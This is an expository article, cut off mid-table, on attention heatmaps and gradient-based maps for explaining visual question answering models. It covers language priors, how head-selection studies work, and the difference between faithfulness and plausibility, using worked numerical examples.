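# Attention heatmaps and guided backpropagation for explaining visual question answering models

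## Visual question answering and the three kinds of map

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a free-form question about an image. In an example from *VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021), a model receives a photograph and the question "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?", and should return "no". VQA models are neural networks, and an answer alone does not reveal which parts of the question and the image it depended on. Researchers therefore draw pictures of what happens inside the network. Three kinds are common: heatmaps that link question words to objects, heatmaps that give an overview of the attention around one chosen token, and maps that mark the question words to which the answer is most sensitive. A token is one unit of the input, such as a word or a piece of the image.

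Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form version of the task in *VQA* and built the dataset that much of the early work used. They collected three questions for each of 204,721 photographs and asked ten people to answer each question. A model's answer counts as fully correct if at least three of the ten people gave the same one. About 89% of the answers are a single word, which makes scoring easy, but a one-word answer reveals very little about how the model arrived at it.

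### Three model designs

The maps that can be drawn for a model depend on its design. *Visual Question Answering*, a survey of the field by Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), sorts image encoders by whether they divide a picture into grid cells, detected objects, or small square patches. The models used in studies of explanation maps appeared in roughly that order.

From 2015 to about 2017, the usual model joined an image network to a recurrent network, which processes the question one word at a time. In the best version that Agrawal and colleagues built, the image network turns the whole photograph into 4,096 numbers and the recurrent network turns the question into 2,048. Further layers reduce each list to 1,024 numbers, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and a small classifier picks one of the 1,000 most frequent answers. This model has no attention mechanism, so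 it has no attention weights to display. Explaining it requires either gradients or occlusion, which means hiding part of the input and measuring how the answer changes. Other models from those years added attention over the image.

Transformers, networks built mainly from layers of attention, dominated visual question answering research from about 2019 to 2021. In these models, an object detector first finds boxes in the image, usually 36 at most, and each boxed region enters the transformer as one token. Jaunet and colleagues describe a compact model of this type in which each region token combines 2,048 numbers for the object's appearance with four for the position of its box. Nine layers process only the words and five process only the regions. Five more layers then pass information between words and regions in both directions. A special token, [CLS], comes before the question, and a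 small network predicts the answer from that token's final state.

The detector limits what any map of such a model can contain. In one case that Jaunet and colleagues studied, a woman was holding a hair dryer, but the detector had not drawn a box around it. Most of the attention computations that connect regions with words linked "holding" most strongly to boxes labelled "hands". That was a sensible alternative, but a reader who didn't know the box was missing could easily mistake the heatmap for evidence of a reasoning failure.

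Current vision-language models are large language models that also take image tokens as input. *MINT* (Wang, Yang and Zhou, 2025) describes the steps for several open models. An encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a token, and an adapter converts these tokens into the format of the language model's word tokens. The language model then processes the instructions, image and question as one sequence and generates its answer token by token. LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied open model, has 576 image tokens in a 24-by-24 grid. Qwen-VL compresses the image to 256 tokens and MiniGPT-4 to 32. These models don't predict the answer from a [CLS] token, so a map usually shows the attention of whichever token the model is generating.

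### Answers that need no image

The concern behind most of this work is that a model can be right without using the image. Asked "What color is the banana?", it can answer "yellow" because that is the usual answer to such a question. This tendency is called a language prior. Agrawal and colleagues used the banana to explain why their models did so well with the question alone:

| Input | Model accuracy | Human accuracy |
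|---|---|---|
| Question only | 50.39% | 40.81% |
| Image only | 28.13% | – |
| Question and image | 57.75% | 83.30% |

The two columns come from different splits of the test data, but the pattern is clear enough. Without the image, the model beat people because, unlike them, it had learned which answers were frequent in the dataset. Adding the image raised the model's accuracy by seven points and people's by more than forty. The effect also varied by type of question. The image raised accuracy from 33% to 44% on "what color" questions but lowered it slightly, from 44% to 40%, on "how many" questions.

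Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, measured how often a model could answer the dataset's questions correctly without looking at the image. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". On questions beginning "Do you see a", a model that always said "yes" would score 87%, because people wrote the questions while looking at the image and seldom asked about objects that were not in it.

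To address this, they had workers choose a second image for each question, from 24 similar photographs, that called for a different answer. Models trained on the old data did worse on the new pairs. The winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge fell from 60.36% to 54.22%, and the recurrent model described above fell from 54.40% to 47.56%. A model that received only the question fell by a similar amount, from 48.21% to 41.40%. Access to the image therefore improved accuracy by about as much as before, and gave the other models little protection where the prior failed. Workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions. A typical case was the best-known example of the problem, which required a picture of a banana that is not yellow.

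Language priors persist in newer models. *CounterCount* (2026) attributes them to how vision-language models are built, since these models inherit the associations of the language model inside them. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked leading models of the time to count. The models' average accuracy was 17.05%.

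Results on colour are more mixed. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five open models 469 recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. The models were right at least 86% of the time when asked for the colour of the object in the image. When asked what colour the object usually is, they often gave the colour in the image instead, and accuracy fell to between 18% and 56%. But on *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), a benchmark that tests for common-sense bias, most models scored around 30% on object colour. The wording of the question also matters. In one case from *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), rephrasing a question without changing its meaning or the image lowered the prior probability of "blue" from above 0.9999 to 0.88, and the model's answer changed from "blue" to "yellow".

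These tests use different images and prompts, so their results cannot be combined into a single rate at which models ignore the image. They still make it unsafe to assume that a given answer depended on the image, and accuracy over a dataset cannot show whether it did. A map of either of two internal quantities, the model's attention weights or its gradients, might show this.

### Attention weights

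Attention is the operation by which a transformer lets one token take in information from others. The model computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it compares that token's query with the key of every token *j*, turns the results into weights and uses them to average the values. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a systematic review that appeared in the journal *Information Fusion* in 2026, give the standard formula, which for a single token reads:

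$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad u_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a manageable range. The first expression is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and the weights of token *i* sum to 1, so α can be read as a share. The result *u* is the weighted sum of the values.

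This example has three tokens: the word "color", the word "banana" and an image region that contains the fruit. The model is updating "banana", whose query is (1, 1, 0, 0). With *d* = 4, the scaling divides each score by 2.

| Token | Key | Score | Scaled | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| "banana" | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
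| region | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (4, 2) |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output for "banana" is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.67 × (4, 2), or about (2.75, 1.58). A heatmap would show a strong link between the word and the region, but it would show the same link if the region's value were (0, 0) and the region added nothing to the sum.

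In layers that connect two kinds of input, the queries come from one and the keys and values from the other, so the share that a word takes from a region is a different number from the share that the region takes from the word. A layer also runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own weights. Anyone who draws a map has to pick a layer and a head or average over several. Information also bypasses attention through skip connections, which carry each token's previous state forward. Kibria and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly overlooked these connections, although a significant share of the information flows through them.

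### Gradients

A gradient measures how much an answer's score changes relative to a very small change in an input value. If raising one input value by 0.01 raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.800 to 0.803, the gradient for that value is about 0.3. Backpropagation, which is also used during training, computes the gradients for all input values in a single pass from the output back to the input.

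Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, brought this idea to VQA. Training uses the gradient of the model's error with respect to its adjustable parameters. They instead took the gradient of the probability of the answer the model had in fact given, with respect to the pixels and the word vectors. In effect they replaced the model *f*, a function of image *i* and question *q*, by its best linear approximation around one particular input (*i*₀, *q*₀):

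$$f(i,q)\approx f(i_0,q_0)+(i-i_0)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial i}+(q-q_0)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial q}$$

Each word enters the model as a vector, so its gradient is also a vector, whose size serves as the word's importance. Each gradient is computed for a particular answer, so the same image and question give one map for "yellow" and another for "green". A given attention head has only one set of weights for that image and question, whichever answer is being explained.

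The approximation holds only close to the input. Consider a toy model in which one value *x* carries all the evidence for "yellow" and the probability of that answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At *x* = 6, the probability is 0.998 and the gradient is about 0.0025. The linear formula predicts that removing the evidence, by setting *x* to 0, would lower the probability to 0.983, but it would actually fall to 0.5. A small gradient can mean that an input is irrelevant, or that it provides so much evidence that a little more or less barely changes the probability.

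### The three practices

In their 2021 paper presenting an interactive tool for inspecting attention, Jaunet and colleagues list these ways of drawing the quantities as current practice and cite one work for each.

Attention heatmaps of heads chosen for their activation highlight associations between words and key objects (*What Does BERT with Vision Look At?*, Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2020). Global overview heatmaps show the attention towards a specific token (*Behind the Scene*, Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020). Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, highlights the most relevant words of the question (*Towards Transparent AI Systems*, 2016). This last paper concerns a recurrent model, an earlier generation of network than the models in the other two.

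Jaunet and colleagues' working hypothesis is that one can see in a model's attention maps whether it is reasoning or exploiting a bias in its training data. This assumption is what makes such maps worth drawing, and much of the later dispute concerns whether it holds.

### From numbers to a picture

For a model with image regions, the simplest display is a table of words against regions, with each cell coloured by its attention weight. A gradient map of a question shades each word by its importance. For a model with image patches, a heatmap can be laid over the photograph, which is more striking. The appendix to *MINT* gives the steps for one head in one layer.

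The procedure starts with the attention weights from the current token to the image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 of these weights, which the program arranges in a 24 by 24 square. It subtracts the smallest weight from each and divides by the range, so that the values run from 0 to 1, then uses a colour map to turn each value into a colour. The program enlarges the coloured square to the size of the image, 336 by 336 pixels, using bicubic interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. It then lays the result over the photograph at 50% opacity. MiniGPT-4's 32 tokens do not form a square, so this procedure does not work for every model.

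The rescaling step deserves the most suspicion. Suppose one head spreads its attention almost evenly over the 576 patches, giving 573 of them a weight of 0.0010 and the other three, which are on the banana, 0.0011, 0.0012 and 0.0013. A second head gives the same three patches 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the others almost nothing.

| Patch | Even head: weight | Rescaled | Concentrated head: weight | Rescaled |
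|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.0010 | 0 | about 0 | 0 |
| Banana, left | 0.0011 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Banana, right | 0.0012 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Banana, centre | 0.0013 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

The two heatmaps are identical, with a sharp peak on the banana against an empty background. In both heads, the image receives 60% of the token's attention or slightly less. But in the concentrated head all of that goes to the three banana patches, while in the even head those patches together receive 0.36% of the token's attention. Rescaling also hides how much attention the image received in total. If every image weight in the even head were ten times smaller, with the difference going to the text, the heatmap would look the same. Because the program rescales each map separately, red patches in different maps need not represent similar weights.

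Enlarging the heatmap also makes it look more precise than it is. Each of the 576 numbers is spread over 196 pixels, and the smooth blending produces rounded contours that can seem to follow an object's outline more closely than a 24 by 24 grid allows. The heatmap still shows where the weights are relatively high, but to judge whether a peak is large, a reader also needs the raw range and the share of attention that went to the image.

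### Faithfulness and plausibility

A well-drawn map can still mislead readers about the model. The literature distinguishes faithfulness, which is how far an explanation shows what the model's answer depended on, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Kibria and colleagues define plausibility as independent of faithfulness.

A heatmap can be convincing without being faithful to the model. Suppose a model is asked what colour a banana is and answers "yellow" from its language prior, while the heatmap highlights the fruit. Most people would find that map convincing. But if the model still answers "yellow" when someone swaps in a photograph of a green banana, the map does not faithfully show where the answer came from. A map that highlighted the word "banana" and nothing in the image would be more accurate for this model, though many viewers would think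 it was a mistake.

Assessing plausibility requires human judgement, or at least a record of what people consider relevant. Faithfulness is tested by intervention, and one common procedure, which Kibria and colleagues describe, masks parts of the input in order of the importance the map assigns them. If the map is faithful, performance should drop steeply when the top-ranked parts are removed first and remain stable when the bottom-ranked parts are removed first.

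Their review also gives an idea of how often explanations use attention. It covers research published from January 2020 to January 2024 on attention-based models that handle several kinds of input or generate output. Of the 52 studies it classifies by explanation method, the largest group, 18, uses attention-based methods, and another eight combine attention with gradients or similar signals. Only three use gradients alone. VQA is a small part of this sample, which also includes work on medical records and machine translation, so the proportions describe the wider field.

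Studies in that field mostly evaluated the plausibility of explanations. Kibria and colleagues counted 81 uses of evaluation methods across the 52 studies. Of these, 47 were qualitative, typically with authors judging whether an example looked sensible or matched expert knowledge, 18 addressed faithfulness, and three were quantitative evaluations with human participants. No study randomised the model's parameters to see whether its explanations changed, a test that would reveal whether a map looks the same regardless of what the model has learned.

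## Attention heatmaps that link words to objects

Researchers often judge attention maps by eye, but maps that link words to objects allow a stricter test. In some photo collections, people have drawn a box around the object that each caption phrase refers to. Researchers can score an attention head's accuracy by comparing its weights with those boxes.

### Making and reading the map

A word-by-region map for one image and one text consists of the word rows and image-region columns from one head's full table of attention weights. A dark cell in the row "dog" means that, in this head, a relatively large share of the attention weight for the token "dog" falls on that region.

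The weights in a row are shares of one word's attention, so a reader can compare them directly. The weights in a column come from different words and need not sum to a fixed total.

The share of a word's attention that appears in the map depends on the model. Two-stream models such as LXMERT have layers in which words attend only to image regions, so each word's row in the map sums to 1. In a single-stream model, words and regions form one sequence and each token divides its attention among all of them, so a word's row may hold most of its attention or almost none.

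VisualBERT is a single-stream model with 12 layers of 12 heads. In one example from *VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019), the words "husband" and "woman" both put significant weight on the woman's regions at first. By the last layers shown, each word pointed to the right person. Li and colleagues read this as the model refining its links from layer to layer. However, they grouped the regions by hand and displayed only the most accurate head from each of six layers.

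### Scoring every head

VisualBERT was trained on about 100,000 photographs with five captions each. Its tasks were to fill in missing words and to tell whether a caption belonged to a photograph. Nothing in this training specified which word went with which region of the photograph.

To find out whether any head had picked up such links anyway, Li and colleagues used Flickr30K Entities, a collection of about 30,000 photographs with nearly 250,000 annotations. For each entity in a caption and each of the 144 heads, they discarded the attention to other words and took the region with the largest remaining weight. The head scored a point if that region agreed with the annotation. *One does not fit all!* (2022), which reuses the rule to compare image encoders, states it formally. A head is correct for a phrase with last token *t* if

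$$\arg\max_{i\in I}\; a_{t\to i}\in I_{g}$$

where *I* is the set of image tokens and *I*<sub>g</sub> contains those that overlap the annotated box.

A head could score well on this test without matching words to objects, because captions tend to mention large, clear objects and a head that always picked such objects would often be right. Li and colleagues therefore compared the heads with a rule that always picks the region the object detector is most confident about. Some heads reached what they call remarkably high accuracy, and accuracy tended to rise in the higher layers.

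Li and colleagues then tested words that do not name an object. In "the man is walking", the verb has no box, but its subject does. They used an automatic parser to identify such grammatical relations in the captions, then measured how often a head's attention from one word led to the region of the related word. For every type of relation, at least one head did significantly better than the detector's most confident choice. The heads they highlight link verbs to their subjects and direct objects, and prepositions to their objects. *What Does BERT with Vision Look At?* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the analysis, calls this syntactic grounding.

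The verb result is limited evidence that attention heads are sensitive to grammar. In a photograph of one man, a head that linked every word of the caption to him would also link "walking" to the correct region. The detector baseline rules out this explanation only to the extent that the man is also the most confident detection. Attention from an unrelated word to the same region would have been a better control.

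### What dropping the text hides

The scoring rule discards attention to words, which can make a weak link appear strong. The two invented heads below both process the word "dog".

| | Head A: weight | Head A: text dropped | Head B: weight | Head B: text dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words together | 0.90 | – | 0 | – |
| Box with the dog | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Box with a ball | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
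| All other boxes | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Once the program drops the attention weights on the text and rescales the rest to sum to 1, both heads show a weight of 0.60 on the dog's box. But when updating the word, head A multiplies the box's value vector by 0.06 and head B by 0.60. If the value vectors are of similar size, the image contributes a tenth as much in head A as in head B.

The rule does not require a clear lead. If 36 boxes share 10% of a word's attention, an even split gives each 0.28%, so a box could win with 0.3%. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote, using the example of a head that gives the image only 10% of its attention. In their plots, smaller, paler dots mark heads that give regions less than 20% of an entity's attention.

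### Linked and random pairs

Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Behind the Scene*, kept the weights as they were and added a control with random pairs. They studied UNITER, a single-stream model with 144 heads, and the two-stream LXMERT, also on Flickr30K Entities. For each annotated link, they recorded the largest weight between the region and any word of the phrase, averaged this over the data, and reported the head with the highest average. They repeated the procedure with a random phrase or region in place of the right one. The results for UNITER were:

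| Type of object | Region to its phrase | Region to random phrase | Phrase to its region | Phrase to random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.165 | 0.106 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| Body parts | 0.108 | 0.084 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| Scene | 0.151 | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| Clothing | 0.157 | 0.092 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Animals | 0.285 | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.047 |
| Instruments | 0.244 | 0.091 | 0.042 | 0.031 |
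| Vehicles | 0.194 | 0.112 | 0.065 | 0.039 |

Regions put more weight on the matching phrase than on a random one for every type of object, most clearly for animals and instruments. But much of the weight doesn't depend on the match. For people, the same head gave the highest average weight with both matching and random phrases, and a random phrase received almost two-thirds as much as the matching one.

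In the other direction, from phrase to region, which is what a word-by-region map displays, the weights are much smaller, and clothing phrases give their own region no more weight than a random one. LXMERT has layers where words do not compete with regions for attention, yet its phrases about people still gave their own region only 0.063 and a random one 0.057, so competition alone does not explain the small weights. Cao and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that the text side of these models takes in little visual information.

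They also tested whether all heads together could detect a link that no single head shows reliably. They trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the attention weights between a region and a phrase across all the heads. The classifier correctly judged whether the region and phrase belonged together 52.04% of the time for UNITER and 53.68% for LXMERT, where guessing gives 50%. It correctly identified which of eight types a link belonged to 75.10% of the time for UNITER and 54.47% for LXMERT, where guessing gives 12.5%.

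The high score on types is not evidence that attention identifies links, because every pair here is a true link. The classifier only has to tell an animal from a vehicle, which it can do if different heads respond to different kinds of object. The figure for guessing also makes the classifier look better than it is if some types are much more common than others.

### Why a clear average can be a poor detector

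The 52% figure is compatible with the visibly higher weights for linked pairs in the table, because a few large weights can raise an average even if most linked pairs look like unlinked ones. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.106 to all 100 unlinked pairs and to 93 of 100 linked pairs, and 0.95 to the remaining seven. The linked pairs then average 0.165, so the two means match those for people in the table. But the best possible detector can recognise only the seven pairs with high weights. It labels everything else unlinked and is right in 107 of 200 cases, or 53.5%. The real weights are certainly less tidy than in this example.

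The classifier's task was also harder than the one used to test VisualBERT's heads. It had to classify each pair separately, using the same coefficients for all photographs, whereas Li and colleagues only checked which region in a photograph received the most attention. Suppose the right region gets a weight of 0.04 and the highest-weighted wrong region gets 0.01 in one photograph, and they get 0.12 and 0.06 in another. Picking the larger weight finds the right region both times, but no single threshold can separate right from wrong regions in both photographs, because the wrong region in the second has a higher weight than the right region in the first.

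If an attention head has a good record of matching words to regions, the strongest cell in a heatmap row may therefore be a fair guide to which region a word goes with. It is much less useful for deciding whether the word has a matching region at all, because the row for an object that is not in the photograph still has a peak after rescaling.

### Localisation heads in current models

Current vision-language models have far more heads, and averaging them all gives a noisy map. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found that a few heads locate objects well. They tested ten models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on descriptions of objects in photographs, and measured the attention from the last text token to the image patches. They used the last token because each token in these models can draw only on earlier ones, so only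 the last can draw on the whole description.

Their selection rule has two criteria. The first is the total attention a head gives to the image, averaged over 1,000 image-text pairs. They discarded heads below a threshold, which was 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The second is spatial entropy, a measure of how scattered the attention is. The program marks every patch whose weight is above the map's mean, groups touching patches into clusters, and computes

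$$H=-\sum_{n} P(C_n)\log P(C_n)$$

where *P*(*C*<sub>n</sub>) is the share of marked patches in cluster *n*. If 40 marked patches form a single cluster, *H* is 0. If they form four separate clusters of ten, *H* is log 4, or about 1.39. For each of the 1,000 pairs, the program lists the ten remaining heads with the lowest entropy. Kang and colleagues then ranked heads by how often they appeared on these lists and called the top three localisation heads.

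In every model, heads that appeared on the list more often also overlapped better with the annotated objects, with rank correlations above 0.7. This result is more convincing because the rule does not use the objects' annotated positions.

To locate objects with the heads, Kang and colleagues smoothed the three maps, added them together, kept the strong patches and drew a box around them. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the annotated box is at least half the area the two cover together. On the validation set of RefCOCO, a standard test of this kind, the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a correct box for 86.5% of descriptions. Shikra-7B, a model trained to produce boxes, reached 87.0%, while the best earlier method without such training reached 65.0%.

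In ablations on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, accuracy was 87.2% when both criteria were used to choose three heads for all images. It fell to 67.4% when the same criteria were used to choose three heads anew for each image, and to 23.9% when heads were chosen only for having the most image attention. Choosing the neatest map for each image favours compact clusters, even when they lie on the wrong object. A head whose attention is compact across many different images is more likely to be following the text.

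Even good heads produce maps that need interpretation. For the description "third from right" in a photograph of bananas, one of the selected heads covered both the third and the fourth banana, and the model located the wrong one. Kang and colleagues present the map as a way to understand errors. It shows that the uncertainty was between two neighbouring bananas, but it doesn't explain why the model miscounted.

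In *FiVL*, Aflalo, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues (2024) produced a different kind of overview called a head summary, a grid with one cell per head, coloured by how well the head's attention matches the outlines of objects. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 samples and looked for a key expression, such as "girl", in the question or the model's answer. For each head, they computed the rank correlation between the attention linking that expression to the patches and a mask of the object. Heads (10, 6) and (14, 11) stood out, where the first number is the layer.

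Kang and colleagues had picked heads 24 and 13 of layer 14 in the same model. The two studies used different images, scores and tokens, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither study shows that its pair is the only one that links words to objects. The quality of the masks may also have affected the choice of heads. GPT-4o chose the key expressions from the text alone, and another program outlined the objects. Twelve annotators checked 557 samples from the dataset and judged only 58% of the masks relevant to the expression. Some expressions, such as "mental game", don't refer to anything with a clear outline in a photograph.

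### Choosing the best of many heads

All these studies search many attention heads and report the best. How much this weakens the evidence depends on when the heads are chosen and how much data the choice is based on.

A single heatmap is the weakest evidence. With 36 regions, a head that placed its largest weight at random would hit the right one with probability 1/36. Among 144 such heads, an average of four would hit it, and the probability that at least one would is 1 − (35/36)¹⁴⁴, or about 98%. Real heads are neither random nor independent, but the calculation shows why a heatmap picked because it looked right for one question is hardly evidence that the head links words to objects.

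Luck affects the best head's score much less on a large dataset. If 144 independent heads all had a true accuracy of 30%, the best would typically score about 42% on 100 annotated phrases, but only about 31% on 10,000. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the scores of VisualBERT's best heads on common phrases, but it is a greater concern for rare grammatical relations. The random-pair control in *Behind the Scene* helps account for this effect because its score also comes from the best of all heads.

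*Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2026) ranked 128 attention heads of Qwen3.5-4B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, by how strongly they attended to the relevant box. The ranking was similar on a separate benchmark, with a correlation of 0.80 and six of the same top eight heads.

Stable rankings still depend on what the researcher measures. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by their attention to a known target region and varied the procedure. The question either asked about a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck."). They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, the words of the question or the generated answer, and used either comics or photographs as images.

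| What changes | Heads shared among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two halves of the same data) | 96–99 |
| Images | 84 (median) |
| Type of question | 55 (median) |
| Tokens whose attention is read | 49 (median) |

Two halves of the same data give almost the same list of heads, so the lists are not due to chance. But measuring attention from a different token changes about half of the heads on the list. This may partly explain why *FiVL* and Kang and colleagues found different heads, since *FiVL* used attention from the key expression and Kang and colleagues used attention from the last text token.

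*Gaze Heads* (2026) uses a more demanding criterion, selecting heads whose attention moves when the question is about a different region, which rules out heads that always prefer the most prominent object. To check that the heads mattered, the study redirected their attention to a different comic panel, and the model's answer changed to match that panel in 83.1% of cases. The study compared this result with only one random set of 100 heads, which Kadir and Sonntag show is not enough. In their own steering test, they measured how much more probable the right answer became when they steered heads towards the right part of the image rather than a wrong one. Single random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 sets of selected heads did significantly better than random sets from the same layers. However, the steering was very strong, and a pilot with weaker steering suggested that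 some selected heads do stand out from random ones at that setting.

Kadir and Sonntag recommend comparing selected heads with many random sets of heads, matched by layer and by how much attention they give to the image. They also ask researchers to state which tokens, questions and images they used to select the heads. It would help if published heatmaps came with the same information and the number of heads the author examined.

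### From an available link to an answer

An attention head that accurately links words to objects shows that the model contains a usable association between them, but not that an answer depended on that association. The VisualBERT study had no answers to explain, because Li and colleagues analysed captions before training the model for any particular task.

When Kang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to state the box for a described object, it was correct in 2.92% of cases on the RefCOCOg test. Reading the box from three of its attention heads gave 82.3%. Part of the gap may reflect poor training in writing coordinates, but the position was available in the attention weights even though the model rarely stated it correctly. Similarly, a sharp link between "knife" and the right box would not establish that a model used the knife's position to answer a question about it.

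The correct link may also appear at a different token from the one whose heatmap is shown. Wang and colleagues compared the attention that their selected heads gave to the relevant object and to an equally large piece of background. When the model's written reasoning stated a visual fact, the object received about 75% of their combined attention. At the final answer token, it received 50%, which is chance. The answer followed from facts the model had already written, so a heatmap for that token would have missed the link.

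Disabling heads gives more direct evidence that a model uses them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, disabling the top four heads lowered accuracy by 13.2 percentage points more than disabling four random heads from the same layers. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) masked 20 heads selected with annotated boxes. This reduced the accuracy of locating objects by up to 80 points and also lowered scores on seven VQA benchmarks.

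A high attention weight is a poor guide to which heads these are. Kadir and Sonntag blocked sets of 100 heads from attending to the image while the model answered multiple-choice questions about it. The probability of the right answer fell by about 0.12 when they blocked heads selected by the attention from the words of an object-naming question, but it did not fall when they blocked the 100 heads that give the image the most attention. This is a problem for the practice of displaying the most active heads.

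A drop in accuracy after masking a head also does not prove that the head does what its map suggests. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the heads most important for naming objects overlapped little with those most important for locating them, yet removing the naming heads also caused a strong drop in locating accuracy. The size of the masking effect also varies between models. In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) selected heads by how well their outputs identified eight functions, including recognising objects and scenes. Masking the top tenth of heads for that function left Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 17% accuracy on it, compared with 86% when random heads were masked. In a small Gemma model, the figures were 63% and 68%.

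These experiments measure average effects over many questions, so a head that is necessary for most of them may still have contributed nothing to the one answer a heatmap is supposed to explain.

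## Heatmaps of the attention around one chosen token

A table of words against regions covers only one attention head, and a model may have more than a hundred. An overview map shows where one token's attention goes in every layer and head. This token is usually the one from which the model predicts its answer.

### Making the map

In each head, the chosen token has a row of attention weights, one for every token it can draw on. With 144 heads and a sequence of 60 tokens, that makes 8,640 numbers. One common way to condense them is to reduce each row to a single number, such as the total weight on image tokens, and colour a grid with one cell per head, arranged by layer. Another is to average the rows across heads and lay the result over the image. The grid shows which heads attend to the image, but not which parts of it they attend to. The overlay shows those parts, but no longer separates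 the heads.

The chosen token also has a column, which holds the weights for other tokens' attention to it, while its row holds the weights for its attention to them. Jaunet and colleagues describe overview heatmaps as showing attention "towards" a token, but *Behind the Scene*, which they cite for the practice, uses the token's row.

The names of directions are also easy to misread, because papers use opposite conventions. In *Behind the Scene*, an arrow from image to text means that a region attends to a word, so information moves from the word to the region. In the tool by Jaunet and colleagues, a "vision-to-language" head is one in which words attend to regions, so information moves from the regions to the words.

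### Modality importance

Cao and colleagues reduced each row of the [CLS] token to two numbers, one for text and one for the image. They call this score modality importance:

$$I_{M,j}=\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{1}(i\in M)\,\alpha_{ij}$$

Here *S* is the whole sequence, *M* is either the text tokens or the image tokens, and α<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that [CLS] gives to token *i* in head *j*. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 for tokens of the chosen kind and 0 for all others, so the formula simply adds up the attention on one kind of input. Here are two invented heads:

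| Token | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] itself | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "color" | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| "banana" | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Separator after the question | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Region with the banana | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Region with the table | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| **Text importance** | **0.55** | **0.05** |
| **Image importance** | **0.20** | **0.10** |

The text and image scores add up to 0.75 in head A and only 0.15 in head B, because they leave out the attention to [CLS] itself and to the separator, a special token that marks the end of the text. A low text score therefore doesn't imply a high image score. Head B gives the image twice as much attention as the text, but averaging the two heads gives 0.30 for text and 0.15 for the image, which makes the model appear to favour text two to one. Averaged over both heads, more than half of the attention goes to the two special tokens.

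Cao and colleagues computed the scores for all 144 heads of UNITER on the captioned photographs of Flickr30K Entities. Text received more attention than the image on average, most clearly in the middle layers. They left out LXMERT because its [CLS] token can attend to only one kind of input in any one layer.

The number of tokens doesn't explain the text's lead, because with a caption of twelve words and 36 image regions, attention spread evenly across all tokens would give the text only a quarter of the total.

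### Why more attention to text is weak evidence

From these scores, Cao and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on text when making decisions. But they ran UNITER on captions, so, as in the VisualBERT study, the model gave no answer that its attention could explain. A caption also repeats much of what the photograph shows. A model may well divide its attention differently for a question such as "What color is the banana?", which doesn't contain the information needed to answer it.

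A more general problem is that tokens take in information from one another. By the time [CLS] attends to the word "banana", that word may already carry information from the image. Another test by Cao and colleagues indicates how much text and image tokens mix. In each layer, an algorithm sorted the tokens into two clusters by their internal states, and a score measured how well the clusters matched the division into text and image, with 1 for a perfect match. In UNITER, the score on the same photographs fell from 0.36 in the first layer to 0.20 in the last. Attention on text tokens late in the network is partly attention on information those tokens took from the image.

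An experiment on a different model shows how much visual information can travel this way. In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) trained a small two-stream model they call an oracle, which received the objects in each photograph from human annotations instead of a detector. They then made the attention weights equal in one group of heads at a time, so that each token took in a plain average, and measured accuracy on GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions about photographs.

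| Heads given even weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.5% |
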